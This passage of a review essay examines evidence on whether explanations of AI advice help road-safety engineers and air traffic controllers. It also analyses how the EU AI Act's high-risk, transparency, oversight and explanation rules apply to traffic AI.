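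The explanations may have made participants more critical of the network, even while they followed its correct advice more often. Participants rated the network as too simple in 24 assessments with explanations and in 14 without, perhaps because the explanations showed what the network left out. The paper calls this difference significant, but it could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

Cruz, Desai and colleagues (2020), in *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, had people build networks themselves. Their software, BARD, guides beginners through choosing variables, drawing arrows, filling in probabilities and querying the finished network. Over two days, 29 people used it to work on three complicated problems, while 30 others had general advice on probability and a blank document. On the questions stated explicitly in the problems, the BARD group earned 48.0% of the marks and the other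 group earned 20.3%.

The result shows that beginners can use a Bayesian network productively, but the BARD group had up to three and a half hours of training, while the others had an hour and a half. The software also did the arithmetic, and the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from understanding the problem better. It also did not test whether people could read a network someone else had built. Even with the software, participants earned less than half of the marks.

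### What an accident display would need

An analyst cannot tell from arrows and probability tables which evidence matters most in a particular accident. A display should list each finding's contribution, as Nyberg and colleagues did, and warn the analyst when that contribution depends on another finding, as the wet road's contribution depends on the injury. It should also show the probability after each step, which participants in the insurance study asked for. This would have revealed the mismatch between the word "weakly" and a rise to 55.3%.

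Starting probabilities need their own explanation. Some participants in that study asked why "no damage" was the most likely result before any evidence was entered, and where the numbers came from. Users of the American weather and traffic network would have had good reason to ask the same, because its records were artificially balanced. A display should state which population each starting probability comes from and how many records each conditional probability is based on.

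Users should also be able to change the evidence. People could then answer the questions that explanations did not help with, such as the one about the ice cream, by entering the new fact and watching the probability. An accident analyst could do the same with a different speed limit, as long as the display warned her that the result does not show the effect of actually changing the limit.

An engineer in an office could use all of these features, but a control-room operator could not read several paths while deciding whether to send help. The operator would probably find it more useful to see one line with the estimate, the strongest finding and any strong finding against it, with the rest available later for reviewing the decision.

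Developers could test such a display by adapting Suermondt and Cooper's design. Analysts would judge each accident first on their own and then with the network, which would include an explanation in half of the cases. Some networks should contain deliberate errors, such as swapped labels for "building" and "topography" or a probability based on two accidents. The developers would then count how often analysts accepted correct predictions and rejected wrong ones, with and without the explanation.

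## Evidence from transport professionals

No published trial seems to have compared the decisions that road-safety engineers, planners or traffic-centre operators make with and without explanations of a model's advice. The claim that explanations help these professionals therefore rests on argument and on experiments with other people. The nearest evidence comes from air traffic controllers, who have tried several kinds of explanation in simulators. Their work differs so much from an engineer's that the results are more useful for designing a trial with road-safety professionals than for predicting its outcome.

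### Claims about trust in crash papers

Researchers have claimed that explanations build trust despite the lack of trials. Madushani, Sandamal and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating expressway traffic crash severity by using logistic regression*, write that their explanations "increase the trust of end-users and domain experts". They trained several models on crashes from Sri Lanka's Southern Expressway and used SHAP and LIME to explain the best one, a boosted tree model. They did not test the explanations on any users or experts.

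Their own paper gives a reason to doubt the claim, because its conclusion about weather contradicts its SHAP plots. In the plots, clear weather has values from 0 to 2 and rain has values from 0 to −2, so the model predicts that a crash in clear weather is more likely to be fatal or serious. Their logistic regression shows the same pattern, with each step from clear to cloudy to rainy multiplying the odds of a fatal or serious crash by 0.35. Yet they conclude that wet weather increased such crashes. That conclusion might lead an engineer to put up warning signs for rain, when the plot might have led them to look at speeds on dry days. Busy engineers could misread such plots too, since highway researchers misread one with five variables.

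Neither reading is a reliable guide to what happens on the road, because Madushani and colleagues deleted repeated records. This cut the data from 4,720 crashes to 279 and raised the share of fatal and serious crashes from about 2% to about 35%. After the deletion, a combination of conditions with hundreds of minor crashes would count no more than a combination with only one.

*From Prediction to Explanation* (2026) makes the milder claim that explainable machine learning can help practitioners "better understand and act upon complex crash risk patterns" at junctions in Idaho. Its stated contributions include a comparison of five models and a case study of 1,549 junctions, but not a trial with practitioners.

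Even careful work on explanations can overlook the people who will use them. *Calibrated and Explainable Gradient Boosting for Road Traffic Crash Severity Prediction* tests whether its explanations are faithful and lists obstacles to using crash-severity models in practice. The list does not include a lack of user testing, although engineers could misread even a faithful explanation.

Similar claims appear in aviation research. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) states that saliency maps, which rank a model's inputs by how strongly a small change in each would alter the output, enhance trust. No controllers took part in the test, which simulated one aircraft flying around one no-fly zone.

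The zone's coordinates ranked highest when the aircraft was close to it. This is weak evidence that the model would avoid a zone somewhere else, because the zone seems to have stayed in the middle of the grid throughout training, so the neural network could not learn what a different position would mean. A controller who trusted the model more because of this map might be mistaken.

### Heat maps in a control simulator

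Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, tested an explanation on professionals. Their 21 participants came from the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. Eleven were experts, mostly instructors, averaging 15 years' experience as controllers. The other ten were students about to finish their training.

In each scenario, some aircraft were on course to come too close to each other, and a genetic algorithm generated new routes. Such an algorithm starts with many candidate solutions, keeps mostly the best, and varies and combines them to produce better ones. This one evaluated candidates by how long any conflict lasted, how long the routes were and how many turns they required.

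A plain display showed the proposed routes, the order of the instructions and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The heat map also showed alternatives the algorithm had tried. Green areas marked route changes that kept aircraft more than seven nautical miles apart, and red areas marked those that did not. A controller could see, for example, whether a flight could turn left instead of right, or how long she could wait before turning it. Using the heat map is closer to changing the evidence in a Bayesian network than to reading a SHAP ranking, because the controller can see what would happen if the proposal changed.

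Participants answered questionnaires and wore electrodes on their scalps. To estimate workload, the researchers divided the strength of a brain rhythm that rises with mental effort by the strength of one that falls with it. They estimated acceptance from the difference in activity between the right and left sides of the front of the brain.

| Measure | Reported effect of the heat map | p-value |
|---|---|---|
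| Workload, from brain activity | Lower | 0.034 |
| Willingness to use the tool, from questionnaires | Higher | 0.048 |
| Acceptance, from brain activity | Higher, but not significant | 0.070 |
| Expected effect on work performance, from questionnaires | No significant difference | 0.620 |

Cartocci and colleagues conclude that visual explanations significantly reduce workload and make controllers more willing to use the system, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. With four measures, a common correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below 0.0125, and none of the four results meets that threshold. Experience had a much clearer effect than the display. Students were more willing than experts to use the tool (p = 0.002) and expected it to affect their work more (p < 0.001), whichever display they saw.

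The lower workload is also ambiguous. A controller may need less effort because the map makes the conflict easier to understand, or because she has stopped checking the proposal. Data on the speed, accuracy and errors of her decisions could distinguish the two, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not collect any. They also do not describe giving participants deliberately wrong proposals, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone would have caught one.

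### The same controllers with the opposite preference

An earlier paper casts doubt even on the result for willingness. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024) describes 21 participants from the same project with the same ages and roles, so they are almost certainly the same people. The experiment in that paper had a third display, a storyboard that presented the solution step by step along with alternatives.

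Both papers measure willingness by combining answers to the same two statements, one about wanting to use the tool in future and one about liking the interface. Hurter and colleagues found the plain display significantly more acceptable than the heat map (p = 0.033) and the storyboard (p < 0.001). On wanting to use the tool, the plain display averaged 3.22 out of 5 and the heat map 2.23. In interviews, all 11 experts and six of the ten students preferred the plain display. Three students preferred the heat map and one preferred the storyboard.

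Neither paper explains the contradiction. Both report that participants answered these questions once for each display, so a different choice of scenarios would not explain it. Adding a storyboard to the analysis should not change which of the other two displays scored higher. One paper may have the direction of the difference wrong. The significance test that Cartocci and colleagues used can show that two sets of ratings differ, but not which is higher. The interviews fit the earlier paper better, since 17 of the 21 participants preferred the plain display. Until someone checks the project's public data, this result should not count as evidence that explanations make controllers more willing to use a system.

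Hurter and colleagues also found no significant difference in trust between the displays. Average confidence ranged from 2.89 to 3.22 out of 5, with the plain display lowest. Students trusted the proposals more than experts did (p = 0.009). Some experts wanted to know more about how the algorithm worked before relying on it, but they wanted to learn this in training or briefings, not while aircraft were converging.

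The experts liked the plain display because it was familiar and let them decide faster. Participants warned that the heat map could hide other information on the radar screen. Several thought that detailed explanations would be more useful for training or planning, when there is more time. An engineer choosing treatments for next year's budget has that time, which is a reason to test explanations with engineers, but these comments don't show that engineers would benefit.

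Some participants, mostly students, said they began to doubt their own solution when the computer proposed a different one. This doubt can help them correct a mistake, but it is dangerous if the computer is wrong.

The experiment came close to testing this. Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied the proposal for up to a minute and then drew the solution they wanted to use. The researchers could have included some proposals that brought aircraft too close together and counted how many participants copied the mistake with each display.

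### Explanations and preferred spacing

In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues describe a larger experiment that recorded what controllers did with the advice. They tested 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the results for 32. The Italian group averaged 21.3 years of experience and the Swedish group 16.5.

Each controller received advice on 18 conflicts between two aircraft. The lowest level of explanation showed the new heading as a line. The middle level added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds, and the highest added a text that included the model's target spacing. Some of the advice imitated the controller's own earlier solutions, some imitated the group's, and some came from a model designed to keep aircraft apart with the smallest detours.

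The researchers expected controllers to respond better to advice with more explanation. They found no significant overall effect, and responses tended to be worse with more explanation. In one Italian scenario, more explanation raised agreement with the group's solutions but lowered agreement with the controller's own type of solution and with the optimised solution.

Part of the reason is that controllers who read the intended spacing can see at once when it differs from what they would have chosen. In that scenario, the optimised advice aimed to keep the aircraft 7.7 nautical miles apart. When given the fullest explanation, controllers who normally left about that much space typically kept the proposed distance, while those with other preferences typically changed it by 2.57 nautical miles. In one Swedish scenario, the typical changes for the two groups were 1.05 and 3.24 nautical miles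 respectively.

This might be a real benefit, because the explanation may have helped people recognise advice they did not want. However, the two groups differed in the same direction with less explanation, though not significantly, so the text may have added little. The optimised advice was also meant to keep aircraft between 6.6 and 10.7 miles apart in all the scenarios, well above the usual minimum of five, so the controllers were judging whether the advice suited them, not whether it was safe. Westin and colleagues describe no deliberately unsafe advice. The Italian controllers could alter a proposal but had no button to reject it.

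Westin and colleagues argue that explanations should make people accept good advice more often and poor advice less often. Appropriate reliance requires both, so a fall in acceptance can be a success when the advice is poor.

Acceptance can also depend on where people think a solution comes from. In an earlier experiment, 16 controllers unknowingly reviewed replays of their own solutions and accepted them more often than other advice. They still rejected some of them, believing that a computer had produced them, so a rejection is poor evidence that the advice was bad. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015) ran a follow-up with 14 controllers to examine whether the rejections came from inconsistency, bias against automation or the influence of the display. Inconsistency is plausible, since most controllers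 in the later Italian and Swedish experiment also varied how they solved the same conflict.

### Mistakes that controllers noticed

The best evidence that explanations help air traffic controllers find mistakes comes from a small British study without numerical results. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while they watched two computer agents, Hawk and Falcon, direct simulated traffic. Hawk follows rules and decides one instruction at a time, while Falcon plans routes for several aircraft together. The display highlighted the aircraft each agent identified as relevant to its decision, listed the agent's recent instructions and, for Falcon, showed the planned routes.

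The controllers noticed that Hawk was treating one aircraft as a risk when they thought it was not. The aircraft behind was only 12 knots faster than the one ahead, so the gap was closing by one nautical mile every five minutes. They could hardly have found this misjudgement without the display, because it concerned what Hawk had taken into account. In another case, they saw that Hawk was still steering an aircraft that should have returned to its own navigation. They could see this mistake in the instructions, and the explanation did not help them understand it.

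Unlike the participants in the other experiments, these controllers clearly received advice they considered wrong, and they caught some of it. But every session included explanations, so the study cannot show how many mistakes they would have noticed without them. It also has no count of the mistakes they missed. The controllers judged what counted as a mistake by their own standards, and an instruction can fall short of those standards and still be safe.

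Controllers trusted the agents less as mistakes accumulated. One described a growing "negativity" towards an agent that repeatedly failed to make an early plan for a pair of aircraft. This was a sensible response, though a survey might record it as a failure of the explanations. Procter and colleagues therefore treat explanations as a way for controllers to decide whether an agent deserves their trust. The controllers also found Falcon harder to interpret because they had to follow plans for many flights at once, even though its display gave them more information.

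### Accepting right advice and resisting wrong advice

A study of operators who watch for cyberattacks on drones uses a method that would suit a road trial. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), participants make a decision before they see the computer's advice and another afterwards. For yes-or-no decisions, the researchers can then calculate two rates:

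reliance on the AI = wrong first decisions corrected after right advice / all wrong first decisions followed by right advice

self-reliance = right first decisions kept after wrong advice / all right first decisions followed by wrong advice

In a hypothetical trial, engineers decide whether each of 100 junctions needs treatment. In 20 cases the engineer is wrong at first and the model is right, in 10 the reverse is true, and in the other 70 they agree.

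| | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions abandoned | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 10 of 20 | 3 of 10 | 7 |
| With explanations | 16 of 20 | 6 of 10 | 10 |

The explanations lead to three more correct decisions, but they also make the engineers worse at resisting wrong advice, since self-reliance falls from 70% to 40%. If the model were wrong in 20 of the cases where the engineer starts out right, and the rates stayed the same, the engineers would correct 10 decisions and abandon 6 good ones without explanations, compared with 16 and 12 with them. The net gain would be four either way. If the model were wrong in more than 20 of these cases, the engineers would make fewer correct decisions with explanations than without them.

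A trial therefore needs to include a realistic share of wrong advice, and its result may not hold if an agency uses the model in a county where the model is less accurate. The French experiments measured neither rate. The early medical experiment with a Bayesian network could not have measured the second rate, because it included only cases where the network ranked the right diagnosis first.

Outside transport, explanations have sometimes improved trust and decisions. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* describes three studies of people who used AI when hunting for mushrooms, where a mistake could be dangerous. Visual explanations led to more appropriate trust and more correct decisions. The radiologists who worked with an overlay on lung images also became more accurate and better at judging when to overrule the model.

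In both cases, the explanation probably directed people to something in an image that they could check themselves. The controllers who caught Hawk's misjudgement could likewise compare the highlighted aircraft with the traffic on the screen. An engineer who reads that darkness contributed 0.07 to a predicted risk has nothing similar to check, unless the display links the figure to crash records or site photographs.

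Explanations helped police officers less with a decision similar to choosing where to place a traffic patrol. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (Mehrotra, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2025), 12 retired Dutch officers and 180 people without police experience used an AI system that predicts crime hotspots. The study compared text explanations, visual explanations, a combination of the two and no explanation. The combination made the officers trust the system more but did not improve their decisions, and no form of explanation produced appropriate trust. Participants often showed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what they already believe. With so few officers, the study could have missed a moderate improvement in their decisions.

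Mehrotra and colleagues also found mixed results in earlier research. In one experiment, visual explanations helped people use a classifier's recommendations more appropriately. In another, feature-based explanations, the type SHAP provides, improved neither reliance nor understanding.

Part of the disagreement may depend on when people see an explanation. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites research in which people relied too much on an AI when it gave written explanations supporting its answer, because they believed plausible text without checking it closely. It proposes showing such explanations only when a user's trust is low. It hypothesizes that users would then reject good advice less often, and that their acceptance of bad advice would rise less than if explanations were always shown.

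Many of the controllers in Toulouse similarly wanted to call up the tools only when they needed them. Cartocci and colleagues also cite a study in which explanations were most valuable when a controller disagreed with the computer or had to document a decision. When the controller agreed with it, explanations were often unnecessary and could add to the workload.

A road agency could ask engineers to assess a junction first and show them the explanation only if the model's answer differed. But it would need to check some of the junctions where the engineers and the model agreed, because if both relied on the same police records, they could overlook the same danger.

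## What European law requires of AI in road traffic

The European Union's AI Act requires some AI in road traffic to be understandable to the people who use it. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, which under point 2 of Annex III include AI used as a "safety component" in the management and operation of road traffic. This probably includes AI that controls traffic signals, but probably not most accident-analysis models. Even high-risk systems do not have to use an interpretable model.

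The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops and supplies a system, from the deployer, who uses it. A road authority is usually a deployer, but it is also a provider if it builds its own tool.

### What counts as a safety component

DATUREX's *Recital 55*, a copy of the passage that explains this part of the Act, gives two reasons for the rule. The failure of a safety component could endanger lives on a large scale and seriously disrupt social and economic life.

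*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, changed the definition in July 2026. A component can now qualify either because its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or because its failure would endanger them. AI used only for non-safety aspects of, for example, service efficiency, convenience or performance optimisation does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A signal controller whose failure would do so therefore qualifies even if its supplier calls it a congestion tool.

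The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, interpret the term more narrowly. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. This test is odd for roads, because a system that warns drivers about a stopped car around a bend protects people but not the road itself. The amended definition refers to people and property, so such a system might qualify under the Act but fail the Commission's test.

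For a system to be high-risk, the draft also requires that a government has designated its deployer as a "critical entity" under a separate directive. The same signal software could therefore be high-risk in one city but not in another. Deployers do not have to tell suppliers about their designation, but they can require high-risk compliance in their procurement documents. The legal basis for this condition is debatable. Point 2 is headed "Critical infrastructure", which the Act defines by reference to that directive, but the entry for road traffic contains no such limit.

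A court may disagree with the European Commission on either point. The general principles part of the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Signal control, incident response and accident analysis

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, helps to classify three kinds of tool.

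| Tool | Nearest example from the Commission | Probable status |
|---|---|---|
| Live signal control | AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights: high-risk | High-risk |
| Incident-response predictor | Warnings of power cuts sent to a grid control centre: not high-risk | Uncertain, but high-risk if it sets priorities for ambulances |
| Retrospective accident analysis for planning | Analysis of grid data for future improvements: not high-risk | Not high-risk |

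Signal control is the easiest case. A supplier would probably not succeed in arguing that a fault in the AI could only cause delays because a separate safeguard in the signal hardware prevents conflicting green lights. The Commission accepts a similar argument for AI that forecasts electricity demand, because other systems handle the core safety functions, but in its traffic examples it counts gridlock and blocked ambulances among the dangers of a failure.

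According to the Commission, a platform that analyses live traffic to improve its flow is not high-risk if it does not directly trigger changes in traffic management. A system that forecasts traffic could therefore be high-risk when software uses its forecasts to change the lights, but not when an operator reads them and changes the lights herself. This distinction relies on the operator catching bad forecasts, and the experiments with air traffic controllers give little evidence on how often she would.

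An incident-response predictor estimates, soon after a crash, how serious it is or how long the queue will become. The Commission gives no road example of this kind, and its electricity examples support different classifications. AI that warns a control centre about a coming power cut is not high-risk, because it is one precaution among several and only adds to the operator's options. But AI that detects anomalies to support decisions about critical functions, such as grid stability, is high-risk. A translation tool for conversations between a transport control centre and drivers is also high-risk, although it only passes on information.

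How much operators rely on the tool seems to matter. A predictor is one more warning if they also have cameras and emergency calls, but if an agency relies on the model instead of watching the cameras, a failure could leave a crash unnoticed.

AI can also be high-risk under point 5 of Annex III, which covers systems intended to dispatch emergency services or set priorities for them. A model that predicts injuries so that ambulances go to the worst crash first would be high-risk under that point, while one that only predicts queues would not.

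Accident analysis for planning is almost certainly outside the high-risk category, because point 2 covers the management and operation of traffic, and choosing which junction to rebuild next year is planning. This holds even though the purpose of the analysis, preventing deaths and injuries, seems to fit the first part of the definition. The high-risk duties would therefore not apply if an agency used the Granada networks or a SHAP ranking of crash factors for planning. A wrong ranking could still lead to deaths if the agency spent money on the wrong junctions as a result.

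The Commission's examples are not entirely consistent. It excludes predictive maintenance from the category partly because the road system can function without it. Yet it includes a detector of heavy objects on weak bridges, which it describes as an additional component that bridge managers do not need. McCann FitzGerald's summary also lists as a safety function the detection of maintenance needs that could directly compromise the infrastructure if nobody dealt with them. A supplier of software that finds cracks in bridges could reasonably be unsure which example applies.

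A system on the Annex III list can be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares for a human assessment. McCann FitzGerald expects this exemption to matter little for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects a road does more than prepare a decision. A supplier of an incident predictor might still claim the exemption, but would have to document why the system qualifies and register it.

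Providers and deployers of any AI system, including planning tools, must take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", which could include teaching analysts what a SHAP value means. The 2026 amendment weakened this duty, and the Act now states that organisations do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

### Transparency to the deployer

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply concise, complete, correct and clear instructions. These must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and how the provider measured it, and the circumstances in which the system may become dangerous. Where appropriate, they must also describe the data behind the system.

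These requirements would have exposed several of the problems in the road-safety studies. Tennessee claimed that its crash forecast was "70% accurate" without defining accuracy, which would not be enough for a high-risk system. A supplier of the American congestion network would probably have to disclose that its labels came from clustering rather than measured queues. Control-room operators would learn more from this than from an explanation of any single prediction.

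None of this requires an interpretable model. Article 13 concerns the deployer's ability to interpret the output, which is possible without following every step of the calculation. The instructions must describe the system's capacity to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A black-box model with good instructions and a SHAP display could comply.

Recital 72 gives some support to a stricter reading, but it would be difficult to derive a ban on black boxes from it. It states that high-risk systems should enable deployers to understand how they work, and a general description of the method might satisfy that. Recitals also do not create duties by themselves, although they help courts interpret a law.

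Rudin suggested a partial ban on black boxes and a duty to report how accurate interpretable methods are, but the Act adopts neither. It also does not reduce the duties of a provider that chooses an interpretable model. A city that controlled its signals with a Bayesian network would have the same obligations as one that used a neural network, although it might find them easier to meet.

Article 13 contains no test of faithfulness either, and the Act does not require a deletion test or anything similar. A provider that presented SHAP values as the causes of crashes might still breach the requirement for correct information.

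### Human oversight and over-reliance

Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
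- ignore, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system safely

For signal control, this would realistically mean that an operator watches for unusual queues and switches a junction back to fixed timings if something goes wrong, since she could not approve every change of the lights. She would need a clear alarm and a working override more than an explanation of why one light stayed green for 40 seconds.

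An incident predictor needs a different kind of oversight, because the operator has to judge each piece of advice. Article 14 mentions "interpretation tools and methods" that can help the operator but does not require any particular one.

The Act calls over-reliance "automation bias" and singles out systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions. But the Commission's draft leaves many advisory traffic systems outside the high-risk category. In road traffic, the duty may therefore apply mainly to systems that act by themselves and tools for dispatching ambulances, rather than to the many dashboards that operators might trust too much.

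Where the duty applies, it is modest. The provider must enable people to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system's output, and a warning during training might be enough. An operator who knows about automation bias can still accept a wrong recommendation, and the article does not require the provider to measure how often that happens. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

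### What road users can ask for

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk AI. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the AI's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 expressly excludes systems listed under point 2 of Annex III. A cyclist injured at an AI-controlled junction therefore has no right under it to learn why the lights changed when they did. A parent whose request for a pedestrian crossing fails because of a planning model has no such right either, since that model is probably not high-risk.

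The exclusion makes some sense for traffic signals, which affect everybody who passes and seldom involve a decision about one person. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, says it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision. Its examples of people this might harm are applicants for jobs and public benefits. But the injured cyclist also has a strong interest in an explanation, and the exclusion applies however serious the harm is.

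Public bodies also do not have to assess how a road traffic system affects fundamental rights before using it, and providers register the system nationally instead of in the EU-wide database. A road user can still complain to the national authority that enforces the Act if she thinks somebody has broken it. She may also have rights under national laws on access to public documents or compensation for injuries, and an investigator or court could then ask for the system's records.

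Ambulance dispatch is different because it comes under point 5, which Article 86 does not exclude. If an AI system gave a crash low priority and help arrived late, an injured person could ask what part the system played. She would be entitled to an explanation of the main elements of the decision, but not necessarily to a full account of the model's calculations.

### When the duties start

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list, which includes road traffic. For AI built into regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028, but most of the requirements for road vehicles will come through separate vehicle legislation.

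If a system was already on the market or in use before the duties start, they apply only after a significant change to its design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A city that has used AI signal control since 2025 therefore has until that date, while a private motorway operator with an equally old system might never have to comply if the design stays the same.

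The extra time depends on when the first unit of a model went on sale, not on when a particular buyer installed it. A supplier that launches a signal controller in 2027 can keep selling the unchanged design after the deadline without meeting the new requirements, but controllers intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The amendment did not change Article 86, which applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then, even for ambulance dispatch.

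The delay is partly due to unfinished technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, in October 2026; the others are still in development. Providers that follow such standards can presume they comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. Until a standard covers transparency and oversight, a supplier of signal software has to decide for itself how much an operator needs to understand.
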